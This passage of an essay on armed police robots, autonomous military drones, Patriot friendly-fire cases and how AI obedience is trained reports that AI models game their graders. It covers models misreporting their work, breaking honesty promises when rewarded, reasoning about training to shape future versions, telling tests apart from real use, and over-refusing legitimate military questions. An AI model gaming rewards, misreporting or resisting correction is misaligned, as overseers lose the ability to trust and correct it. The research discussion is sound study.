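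This was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. People chose the target, drove the robot and detonated the bomb, so the attack was not autonomous under either the American or the Red Cross definition. Michael Horowitz, then a political scientist outside government, made a similar point in Connecticut Public's *Robot Used By Dallas Police To Kill Gunman Sparks Debate* (2016). He added that some people wondered whether police would use lethal force more readily when they were not in danger themselves.

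Brown said every other option would have exposed officers to grave danger, and that he would do it again. Critics replied that the police could have waited, since Johnson was cornered and could not easily reach anyone else. Joe Pappalardo, then editor of the Dallas Observer, answered that a bomb threat made waiting dangerous too, according to the newspaper's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023).

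Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018, but the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). The transcripts would show how specific Johnson's bomb threats were and whether he might still have surrendered.

### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

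Dallas's police chief made his decision during an emergency. San Francisco's police had to raise the question publicly beforehand, because a California law, AB 481, requires police to get local approval for their policies on military equipment. In November 2022 the department asked the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, for permission to use robots for deadly force. IET's *San Francisco bans the use of killer police robots* reports that the department planned to equip the robots with explosive charges, not guns, to break into fortified buildings that held violent or armed people.

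The policy allowed deadly force only if lives were in imminent danger and officers could not subdue the threat by other means. Police Chief Bill Scott called it a "last resort option" at a time of mass violence, according to Funcheap's *Killer Police Robots Won't Be Coming to SF After All* (2022). The supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three.

Opponents then held a rally, and more than 50 local organisations signed a letter against the policy, EFF reported. Some argued that exceptions for emergencies would gradually widen. Another objection, quoted in Mission Local, was that the policy would make "state violence more remote, distanced, & less human". A week after the first vote, the board unanimously banned lethal robots for the time being and returned the question to a committee. The supervisors could still allow them in limited cases later, according to OPB's *San Francisco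 supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022).

The vote shows that public opposition can stop a police force from arming its robots, but only if the public learns of the plan in time. Dallas held no such vote before its police acted, and in 2023 they said they still had the option. By then few other forces had shown interest. The Dallas Observer attributed this to the price of the robots and to how rarely a situation clearly calls for blowing one up.

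### Why police and armies automate different steps

Jamming led engineers in Ukraine to automate the last seconds of a drone's attack first. Police departments have instead started with the flight to the scene, mainly to save time and staff. This flight is easy to automate because satellite navigation works and the emergency call supplies the address. Criminals rarely jam a city's radio links, so an operator can still watch and steer the drone at the scene, where judgement matters most.

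A deeper difference between war and policing is legal. In war, a soldier may usually attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, unless the fighter is surrendering or wounded and out of action, whereas a police officer may not kill people because they belong to a category. The United Nations' principles on police use of force, adopted in 1990, allow firearms only when less extreme means are insufficient. The American constitutional standard is looser, requiring that force be reasonable in the circumstances, but it too depends on what a particular person was doing. Lawful policing therefore has no real equivalent to a weapon that attacks whatever matches a target profile. Software might recognise a rifle, but it would also have to judge whether the person holding it is a robber, a hunter or an officer in plain clothes.

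Police also work among bystanders almost all the time, whereas an army can sometimes send its weapons into an area that civilians have left. A police robot in a shopping street may meet hundreds of people for every suspect. Courts examine police work one case at a time, so a defence lawyer can question a single sentence in an AI-written report. A military commander may instead judge targeting software by its average results over thousands of strikes. Court scrutiny makes errors in policing more likely to be discovered, but it protects people less when a case ends in a plea deal or the police withhold evidence.

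### Would armed robots reduce the use of force?

The best argument for police robots is that they never need to shoot in self-defence. An officer who enters a dark room and sees a man reach into his coat may fire out of fear. If a robot enters first, its operator can wait to see what the man takes out. If it is a gun, the police may lose a machine. The operator can keep talking, use tear gas or leave the man alone for hours. On this view, sending machines first should reduce deaths among officers and suspects, even if the machines are armed.

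Critics answer that the same safety removes a reason for restraint. A police chief who must risk officers' lives to storm a building has a strong incentive to keep negotiating. In Dallas the robot removed most of that risk, and the police used it to kill Johnson instead of waiting longer. The robot was not destroyed, so the department could have used it again. The high price that the Dallas Observer cited is becoming less of an obstacle, because much cheaper FPV drones can also carry explosives.

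Dallas is only one case, and it can support both sides, since storming the building might have killed more people. The spread of surveillance drones is better evidence of how police behave when a tool becomes cheap and safe to use. Departments bought drones for emergencies and now send them to noise complaints. Armed robots would face much stricter legal limits, so the comparison does not prove they would spread the same way. But it gives lawmakers a reason to set those limits before police buy the robots.

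Those limits would largely determine whether armed robots reduced killing. If operators could use deadly force only to protect a person in immediate danger, not the robot, the police would keep most of the benefit of sending a machine first. The rule would still be hard to apply in some cases. The Dallas police could have argued that Johnson, with a rifle and perhaps a bomb, was an immediate danger to anyone nearby, and their critics could have replied that everyone else could move away.

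## How reliability is tested and improved in use

Armies and police forces keep changing the software in their machines after deploying them. In Ukraine, developers retrain the models that recognise targets because the targets keep changing. Retraining makes the machines better at their current task, but last month's test may have covered an older version of the software and different enemy tricks.

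### The retraining cycle

Suppose Russian crews start fitting steel cages to their tanks. A model trained on older pictures may no longer recognise the tanks, as CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* points out. Ukrainian drones film the caged tanks, and people mark and label them in the footage. Engineers retrain the model with the new pictures, test it on others kept out of the training, and send the new version to the drones. Once the Russian crews notice the cages no longer help, they try something else.

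According to CSIS, the Avengers team in Ukraine's Defence Ministry first trained its models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads, to follow Russian columns in 2022. After Russian forces left northern Ukraine, most of that traffic stopped and the models became much less useful. The team switched to drone footage, in which vehicles vary more in size and angle. Volunteers and private companies shared the labelling, so the team wrote common standards for them. To detect models that recognise only the pictures they were trained on, it also built a separate validation set, which shares no pictures with the training data and includes tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

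Ukraine has far more footage than people can label. DW reports an archive of more than two million hours of combat drone video, growing by over five terabytes a day. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, the Avengers dataset holds more than 5 million labelled frames, mostly from the army's Delta battle-management system. At 30 frames a second, two million hours contain about 216 billion frames, or roughly 43,000 for each labelled one. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they don't all need labels, but someone has to find the few that show something new.

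More than 100 Ukrainian companies train models in another secure database, the Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom to train AI*. It holds ordinary and thermal images of flying targets in different weather and at different times of day. Russia's Defence Ministry has a similar service that gives developers data from combat, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

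The clearest figure for the length of a cycle comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound. According to CSIS, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon, and then updates every station remotely. CEPA puts the cycle for front-line technology in general at months, or sometimes weeks. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews, also describes a cycle of weeks. Both sources cover drone development as a whole, so retraining a vision model may take more or less time.

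The data also have gaps. Ukraine removes identifying details from the footage and delays its release to protect its soldiers, so outside developers train their software on slightly outdated material. A drone that loses its link sends back no video of its last seconds, so unless a second drone films the strike, developers will have the least footage of the attacks that the software must complete alone.

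### What a clean test can prove

Engineers can run a recognition model on thousands of stored pictures in minutes, but only flights test the whole weapon, including its camera, steering and response to a lost link. An army might, for example, fly an autonomous drone 3,000 times without it ever attacking anything it should not.

If the chance of a wrongful attack is *p* on every flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* clean flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean flights is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. The test therefore rules out rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, but it does not rule out lower ones. For any large number of trials, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3. This gives a simple rule:

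**highest plausible failure rate after *n* clean trials ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

The table applies the rule to 100,000 sorties and to 200,000 sorties in a month, because Molloy reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025. The last column shows what the same limits would mean if all of those drones selected their own targets, though few if any did.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Wrongful attacks in 100,000 sorties | Wrongful attacks in 200,000 sorties |
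|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | up to 1,000 | up to 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | up to 100 | up to 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | up to 10 | up to 20 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | up to 1 | up to 2 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But a drone that would make 23 wrongful attacks in 100,000 sorties has an even chance of completing 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack.

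The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after an error. CSIS puts Zvook's false positive rate at 1.6 percent, which is good enough for its purpose because crews usually respond to an alert by switching on a radar and looking. Drones that attacked the wrong object in 1.6 percent of sorties would make 1,600 such attacks in 100,000 sorties.

Frequent updates make testing harder. If developers release a new version every week, 3,000 test flights per version means about 430 a day, and the results apply for only a week. An army is more likely to fly a few trials, check the model on stored pictures and assume that the rest works as before. That assumption is often right, but retraining a neural network to recognise caged tanks can also unintentionally change how it labels tractors.

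### When war differs from the test

The rule also assumes that the test flights are representative of future sorties. If all 3,000 flights are flown against the same five vehicles on one training range, they provide little evidence of how the weapon will perform against a different vehicle elsewhere.

Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake guns, which can make a drone waste its charge. Uniforms can cause worse errors, because a model that separates friend from enemy by clothing may fail when one side issues new winter coats. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that weaken ordinary and infrared cameras, and says that dense towns often confuse even advanced systems and trained operators. Civilians are the hardest to include in a live test because safety officers clear the range first, so even repeated flights can't show whether a drone would wrongly attack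 a farmer carrying a length of pipe.

Suppose, for example, that a drone never makes a mistake in clear weather but attacks the wrong object in 2 percent of sorties over snow. An army that tests it 3,000 times in clear summer weather will see no mistakes. If a tenth of its next 100,000 sorties are over snow, it will make about 200 wrongful attacks, twice the limit that the test seemed to establish.

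Unlike snow, enemy forces adapt to the software. Once they learn that a certain cage or paint pattern confuses the model, they will put it on every vehicle, so a weakness that was rare in testing can become common within weeks. Testers can look for such weaknesses by trying to fool the drone. This finds more faults than ordinary flights do, but the failure rate in these tests is not an estimate of how often the drone will fail in war.

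### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer classifies flying objects mainly by how they move. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto launches.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. As the Tornado began its descent, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

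The inquiry summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found several causes. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just the known threat from Iraq. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, but received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.

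The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The aircraft's return route had been planned without considering where the Patriots were.

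US Central Command found that the crew had not been negligent and had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). So another crew following the same rules in the same position might well have fired too.

After this, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied them. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains how this safeguard contributed to the second shooting. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years.

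On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which used its own seeker for the final approach, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

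Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, and then a second battery did too. Each became more confident because the others agreed, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. This account explains why nobody stopped the launch, but Hawley's better explains why the system fired. The two conflict on whether the officer meant to launch, and the published summary lacks the detail to settle this. Either way, similar radars running similar software can make the same error, so the second battery's agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

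The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's whole record in the war. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, eight with confirmed success and the ninth with probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, a loss rate of about 1 in 20,000 sorties. That rate is the one that matters to a pilot. But the Patriots fired at only 11 targets or supposed targets, and two of those, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft, which is the figure an officer should consider when deciding whether to believe the next alarm.

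About 60 Patriot batteries had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. The board blamed the identification equipment, which had already performed badly in many exercises, and poor data links between air-defence systems. It also criticised a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The coalition controlled the air, so almost any aircraft over Iraq was its own. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, proposed the simpler remedy of much stricter rules on when to fire if the Patriot could not tell aircraft from missiles.

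### How a trial becomes routine

Hawley writes that engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its initial guidance was that crews should not use this mode, because the lower sky was too crowded and ambiguous.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched on the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down. Scientists disputed how many Scuds the Patriots had hit. The Army was nevertheless confident in the system after the war, relied more on the automatic mode, and gave its crews less training and experience. In 1992 Hawley warned about this in a paper, and 12 years later an Army investigator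 told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

No single decision in that history looks reckless. The Army needed the automatic mode to defend against ballistic missiles, and a system that seems to work appears to need less supervision. The mistake was to assume that a system trusted against ballistic missiles could also be trusted when friendly aircraft were in the sky.

Drones could follow the same path. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its newest interceptor drones already destroy Shahed attack drones autonomously, and UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* cites success rates of up to 95 percent for AI-assisted interceptors. As with older air defences, success against distinctive targets in a mostly empty sky is little evidence that software could tell a soldier from a farmer. But such success, like the higher hit rates from terminal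 guidance, makes the next request for permission easier to grant.

Human checks can also weaken while the rules stay the same. Ukraine's ministry still requires a person to verify targets in the final stage. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that this protection is an illusion because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. His claim is too strong for operators who have time to check, though automation bias may well grow after 500 correct suggestions in a row.

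A commander might then let drones finish an attack without confirmation if the link fails, and later let them search a small area by themselves. If each step relies on the record of the one before, nobody may ever test the final combination of software, target and permission. Software updates make this worse, because the permission stays in force after the tested version has been replaced. The Patriot shows why updated software is worth testing again. Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of its software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. He also complained that the Pentagon left most evaluation until development was nearly complete, when there was little time or money for a redesign.

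After an accident, a military can restore tighter limits on firing a weapon. After the second shooting, by which time three airmen had died, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Similar limits still applied in 2017.

### Tired soldiers and identical machines

Supporters of automation argue that a machine only has to be better than the person it replaces. Soldiers make many mistakes, especially when they are frightened or have not slept. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) cites estimates that friendly fire causes up to a fifth of all casualties in war. Software does not tire or panic. If it attacked the wrong target half as often as soldiers do in the same conditions, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

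Public accounts of accidents rarely allow that comparison. When Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, early reports differed on whether they had used a Patriot or a fighter jet. On 4 December an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Central Command's statement in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). It is unclear from the statement whether a person or a program made the error. A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same targets, including some at the end of a long night shift, and count the wrongful attacks by each.

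Identical machines that won such a contest could still be more dangerous in one respect, because they can all fail at once. If 1,000 soldiers each make one attack a day and independently choose wrongly 1 percent of the time, they will make about ten wrongful attacks a day and very rarely more than 20. A force of 1,000 identical drones attacking at the same rate might make no mistakes for 99 days, then all fail on the hundredth, when the enemy introduces a new decoy. The drones would also average ten wrongful attacks a day, but all 1,000 would happen on the same day.

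The contrast is less sharp in practice, because soldiers share errors too. The Patriot crews had all learned to trust the same system. Identical machines are also easier to correct after a failure, because one update can fix every copy, while an army has to retrain soldiers in groups. The harm from a shared fault depends on how many attacks take place before someone finds it. At 200,000 sorties a month, a flaw that affects 1 in 100 would cause about 470 wrongful attacks in a week. Zvook's team needs that long just to collect data on a new sound.

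The case for machines is therefore strongest where people can see the results quickly and stop the whole fleet, as in air defence over open country, and weakest for drones that send no data back. An army can give each update to a few units first, so that a new fault does not reach every drone at once. It can also use models from several developers, in the hope that they will fail in different ways. In Ukraine this may protect less than it seems to, because many developers train on the same government datasets. If those datasets contain few pictures of civilians, models from different companies may all make the same mistake.

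## What obedience means in a machine and how it is trained

Retraining can make a machine more skilled, but the machine may still do something its commander did not want. People who ask for "obedient" machines can mean at least four things: that the machine does what a person said, does what the person meant, accepts correction, or refuses unlawful orders. A machine can have any one of these qualities without the others.

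### One order to clear a building

Suppose a captain orders a group of armed robots, run by a general-purpose model, to "clear the building at the end of the street". Enemy fighters have been shooting from the top floor, and the captain wants them gone. A family is hiding in the cellar.

| Meaning of obedience | What the robots do | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what was said | Remove everyone from the building | They drive the family into a street under fire |
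| Doing what was meant | Drive out the fighters and leave the family alone | The captain wanted the building empty because artillery was about to hit it |
| Accepting correction | Stop when the captain calls off the attack | The enemy fakes the captain's signal to stop |
| Refusing unlawful orders | Refuse if the captain adds "take no prisoners" | They mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one, and soldiers die waiting for help |

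The guidance software on an FPV drone only carries out its instructions, and the pilot can stop it only if the design allows it and the link still works. A general-purpose model can also try to infer what a person meant and judge whether an order is lawful, and these aims can conflict with accepting correction.

Suppose a captain orders robots to attack a group of fighters, then learns halfway through that a family is in danger and orders the robots to stop. The model controlling them calculates that the captain still wants the fighters gone and that stopping would expose friendly troops, so the robots continue. The calculation may be correct given the model's information, but that information doesn't include the family. People most need to correct a machine when it is confident and wrong, so it must stop when ordered, even if it estimates that they would want it to continue.

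Refusing an order can look like resisting control, but designers can mostly separate the two. They can build a robot that refuses anyone's order to kill prisoners but still lets any authorised person switch it off. Stopping a robot is usually safer than letting it overrule its commander, though one that halts while leading a family to safety would leave them in the street.

That separation fails when correction includes retraining. If a robot refuses a general's order to shoot prisoners, the general could have engineers retrain it to obey, and a robot that accepts every correction would accept that one. Its refusals therefore protect prisoners only as long as the people who control its training want them to.

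### Examples, ratings and written principles

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. At this stage it has little tendency to follow instructions. Given the words "clear the building", it might continue with a scene from a war novel.

Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, which makes similar responses more likely. Next they collect ratings. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each answer a score, usually on the assumption that:

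**chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))**

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, people should prefer A about 88 percent of the time. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This last step is called reinforcement learning. OpenAI used the whole sequence for InstructGPT in 2022, and Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calls it the canonical recipe.

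Developers now also use automatic checks, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Lambert describes reinforcement learning across about a million practice environments and says this stage now generally takes more computing power than the initial training on text. One recent model, Beam, trained on text for just under four weeks using 6,144 chips, then had four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500. The reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as the training on text.

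Companies also write principles for how their models should behave, and people or other models can grade answers against them. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules first, then the instructions of a business that builds on the model, then those of the person using it. If an army bought such a model and left it unchanged, the supplier's rules would take priority over a captain's orders.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's equivalent, its constitution for Claude, are both provisional. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that the Model Spec covers only the next zero to three months and that Anthropic expects to make important changes to its constitution. But Forethought argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence how later ones behave. If so, military models built on commercial ones may keep behaviour that companies chose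 for office workers and students.

### Why training rewards what the grader sees

The grader, whether a person or a program, can reward only what it can detect. Suppose a model practises clearing simulated buildings and then reports on each attempt. It gets 1 point for reporting that it searched every room and 0 for reporting that it missed one. If it falsely reports that it searched every room, it still gets the point unless the grader notices, in which case it loses points.

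Let *c* be the chance that the grader catches a false claim and *P* the penalty. A false claim then earns (1 − *c*) − *cP* points on average. If the grader catches one false claim in ten, this is 0.9 − 0.1*P*, so honesty scores better only if the penalty is more than 9 points. If the grader catches half, any penalty above 1 point is enough. Better checking therefore greatly reduces the penalty needed, but a model can also raise its score by making false reports that are harder to catch.

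Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program or playing down problems in their work. AI agents deployed by companies have also exceeded their instructions.

A widely repeated 2023 story about a military drone attacking its operator in a simulation describes events that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles and killed its operator for forbidding some of the strikes. After training penalised this, he said, the drone destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages. News sites reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken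 and had been describing a hypothetical case.

The story correctly describes how a careless scoring rule could reward disobedience, but it is not evidence that any drone has behaved this way. Training could produce such behaviour only if the simulation let the drone attack its operator, and the drone tried it and scored more points as a result. Awarding points only for approved strikes would remove that particular incentive.

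### An experiment on reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is behaviour aimed at a high score in training rather than at what the score was meant to measure. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

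The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks. If a copy's style follows the grader's supposed taste in both cases, the model is working for the grader. The measure is the difference between two rates:

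**reward-seeking gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party does not − rate when the preferences are swapped**

The documents described what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. Stating the preferences in the request would have been easier, but a model may recognise such a request as a test and give the answer it thinks the tester wants. To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the team correctly identified which party each model served.

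The team then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little.

In another test, closer to a military problem, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

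The late version already broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents about finished tasks did not make it dishonest. The documents about honesty made an already dishonest model behave well, apparently because it predicted a reward for doing so. An army that saw only the 9 percent figure would think the model was fairly honest.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, because the researchers changed the models' beliefs directly and saw their behaviour change. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because the o3 versions lacked the safety training a company would normally add, most of the tasks involved programming, and the invented documents may have differed in ways that favoured one party.

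The effect may also depend on the model. In December a pseudonymous researcher tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (vigji, 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). One person's attempt on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seekers.

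### Why varied training may make it worse

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, provided that training is varied enough. To see why variety matters, suppose a model has 10,000 practice attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can be rewarded at most 100 times, while reward-seeking can be rewarded on every attempt. If the same attempts are spread over 10,000 kinds of task, the narrow habit can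 be rewarded only once, but reward-seeking can still be rewarded 10,000 times.

Varied training and testing are the usual remedy for a machine that fails in snow because it was trained in sunshine. This remedy is still sound for a small vision model that only labels tanks, because such a model has no concept of a grader to please. If the prediction is right, though, the same variety could make a general-purpose model that plans missions more skilled but less obedient, and developers would have to test both skill and obedience. The prediction comes from theory and experiments on AI training in general, and no public test has measured the effect in a military model.

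### Models that take their own training into account

Retraining is the main way to correct a model's habits, so it matters whether a model can anticipate it. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the Chinese model's written reasoning occasionally considers how its present actions might shape future versions. For example, it sometimes reasons that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It did this unprompted, on tasks that did not mention training.

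In the published examples, the model appeared to be protecting goals that it took to be its developers'. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training would not change it, and then pursue its own goals afterwards. Højmark and Newman have no evidence that GLM-5.3 does this. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

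A commander could not easily detect such a model in an exercise. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in exercises may be a poor guide to how a model would behave in battle. Testers can make exercises more realistic or search the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but that reasoning may leave out some of what affects its behaviour.

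### Models that refuse military questions

Armies also complain of a more ordinary kind of disobedience: commercial models refuse legitimate questions about weapons or terrorism. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They work for EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds military models. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that they considered realistic and common but likely to be refused.

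The 31 public models in the study answered between 1.5 percent (OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano) and 66.7 percent (the Chinese model DeepSeek R1) of the questions. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures do not measure how often a model would refuse a typical staff officer. The company behind the study also sells an alternative to the models that did badly. Still, an officer who needs to know how a bomb-maker works to protect a convoy would find most of these models unreliable.

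Military training alone barely reduced refusals. EdgeRunner built one of its models by training an open OpenAI model on military material, and the share of questions refused fell from 97.0 to 96.7 percent. The company then edited the military model directly to suppress refusals, and tested lighter and heavier edits. The table shows changes relative to the unedited military model's scores.

| Version of the military model | Questions answered | Average change on military tasks | Average change on general tasks |
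|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0% | none | none |
| Light edit | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Stronger edit | 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| Heavy edit | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Heaviest edit | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

The light edit lowers performance only slightly on average, but the losses are larger on some tests. Even the lightly edited version scored 13 percent worse on a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. An officer may prefer a model that refuses openly to one that answers more often and is wrong more often, because after a refusal the officer at least knows to look elsewhere. FitzGerald and colleagues consider editing a stopgap. They argue for building military models without the safety training that causes such refusals, while keeping other safety behaviour.

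The study tested answers to questions, not obedience to orders, but it is also relevant to unlawful orders. The questions were legitimate, so the models seem to have refused because of the topic. A model that avoids the subject of explosives has not learned to tell an army medic from a war criminal, and removing its refusals does not teach it the difference. The study did not test whether the edited model would help with a war crime. It did show that an organisation with full access to a model can remove most of its refusals with a small average loss of skill.

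### Whether the market will reward real obedience

Optimists expect commercial pressure to make models steadily more obedient. A customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files will complain or change supplier, and an army has more at stake than most customers, so developers lose money whenever a failure becomes known. Training on examples and ratings has also already turned programs that merely continued a text into assistants that usually do what people ask. On this view, the o3 results show why companies add safety training before they sell a model, but the results do not predict how the finished product will behave.

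Pessimists reply that a customer is another grader for the model to satisfy. Customers pay for what they can see, so a false report that every room is empty satisfies them until someone finds one occupied. Højmark and colleagues add that safety training may not solve this. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the same score as a model that shares its developers' aims, so training does not penalise it. The reward-seeking model may learn only when good behaviour is rewarded.

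Both sides are probably right, but about different failures. Market pressure should reduce failures that customers notice quickly and can trace to the model, but it will do less about rare or hidden ones. A drone pilot with a working video link sees a miss within seconds, and an army can compare suppliers by their hit rates. But a headquarters may never learn that a summary left out the only report of a clinic. Secrecy weakens the pressure further, because an army that discovers a fault may not tell other customers.

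Experiments like the one on o3 would best support the optimists if they used finished models and found that the models' behaviour no longer depended on what they believed the grader wanted. The result on Olmo 3 is a small step in that direction. Until there are more such results, a fall in complaints is good evidence that models have become more useful but weak evidence that they would obey in untested situations. If a whole force ran on a model whose obedience was this uncertain, its commanders could lose control of the force.

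### Training AI to obey the law

A machine that always did what its commander meant would also commit a war crime if ordered to. Military law generally lets human soldiers presume that orders are lawful, but they must refuse manifestly unlawful ones, such as an order to kill prisoners. In 2025 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed a similar duty for machines, which they call "law-following AI". AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, would be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. They would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when ordered to.

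The alternative, in their words, is "AI henchmen" that would break the law whenever that served their masters. The case for the proposal is strongest where machines replace people who might have refused an order. A commander who wants prisoners killed must now find soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse or report the order. A leader who wants troops for a coup faces the same obstacle. Machines that obeyed every order would remove it.

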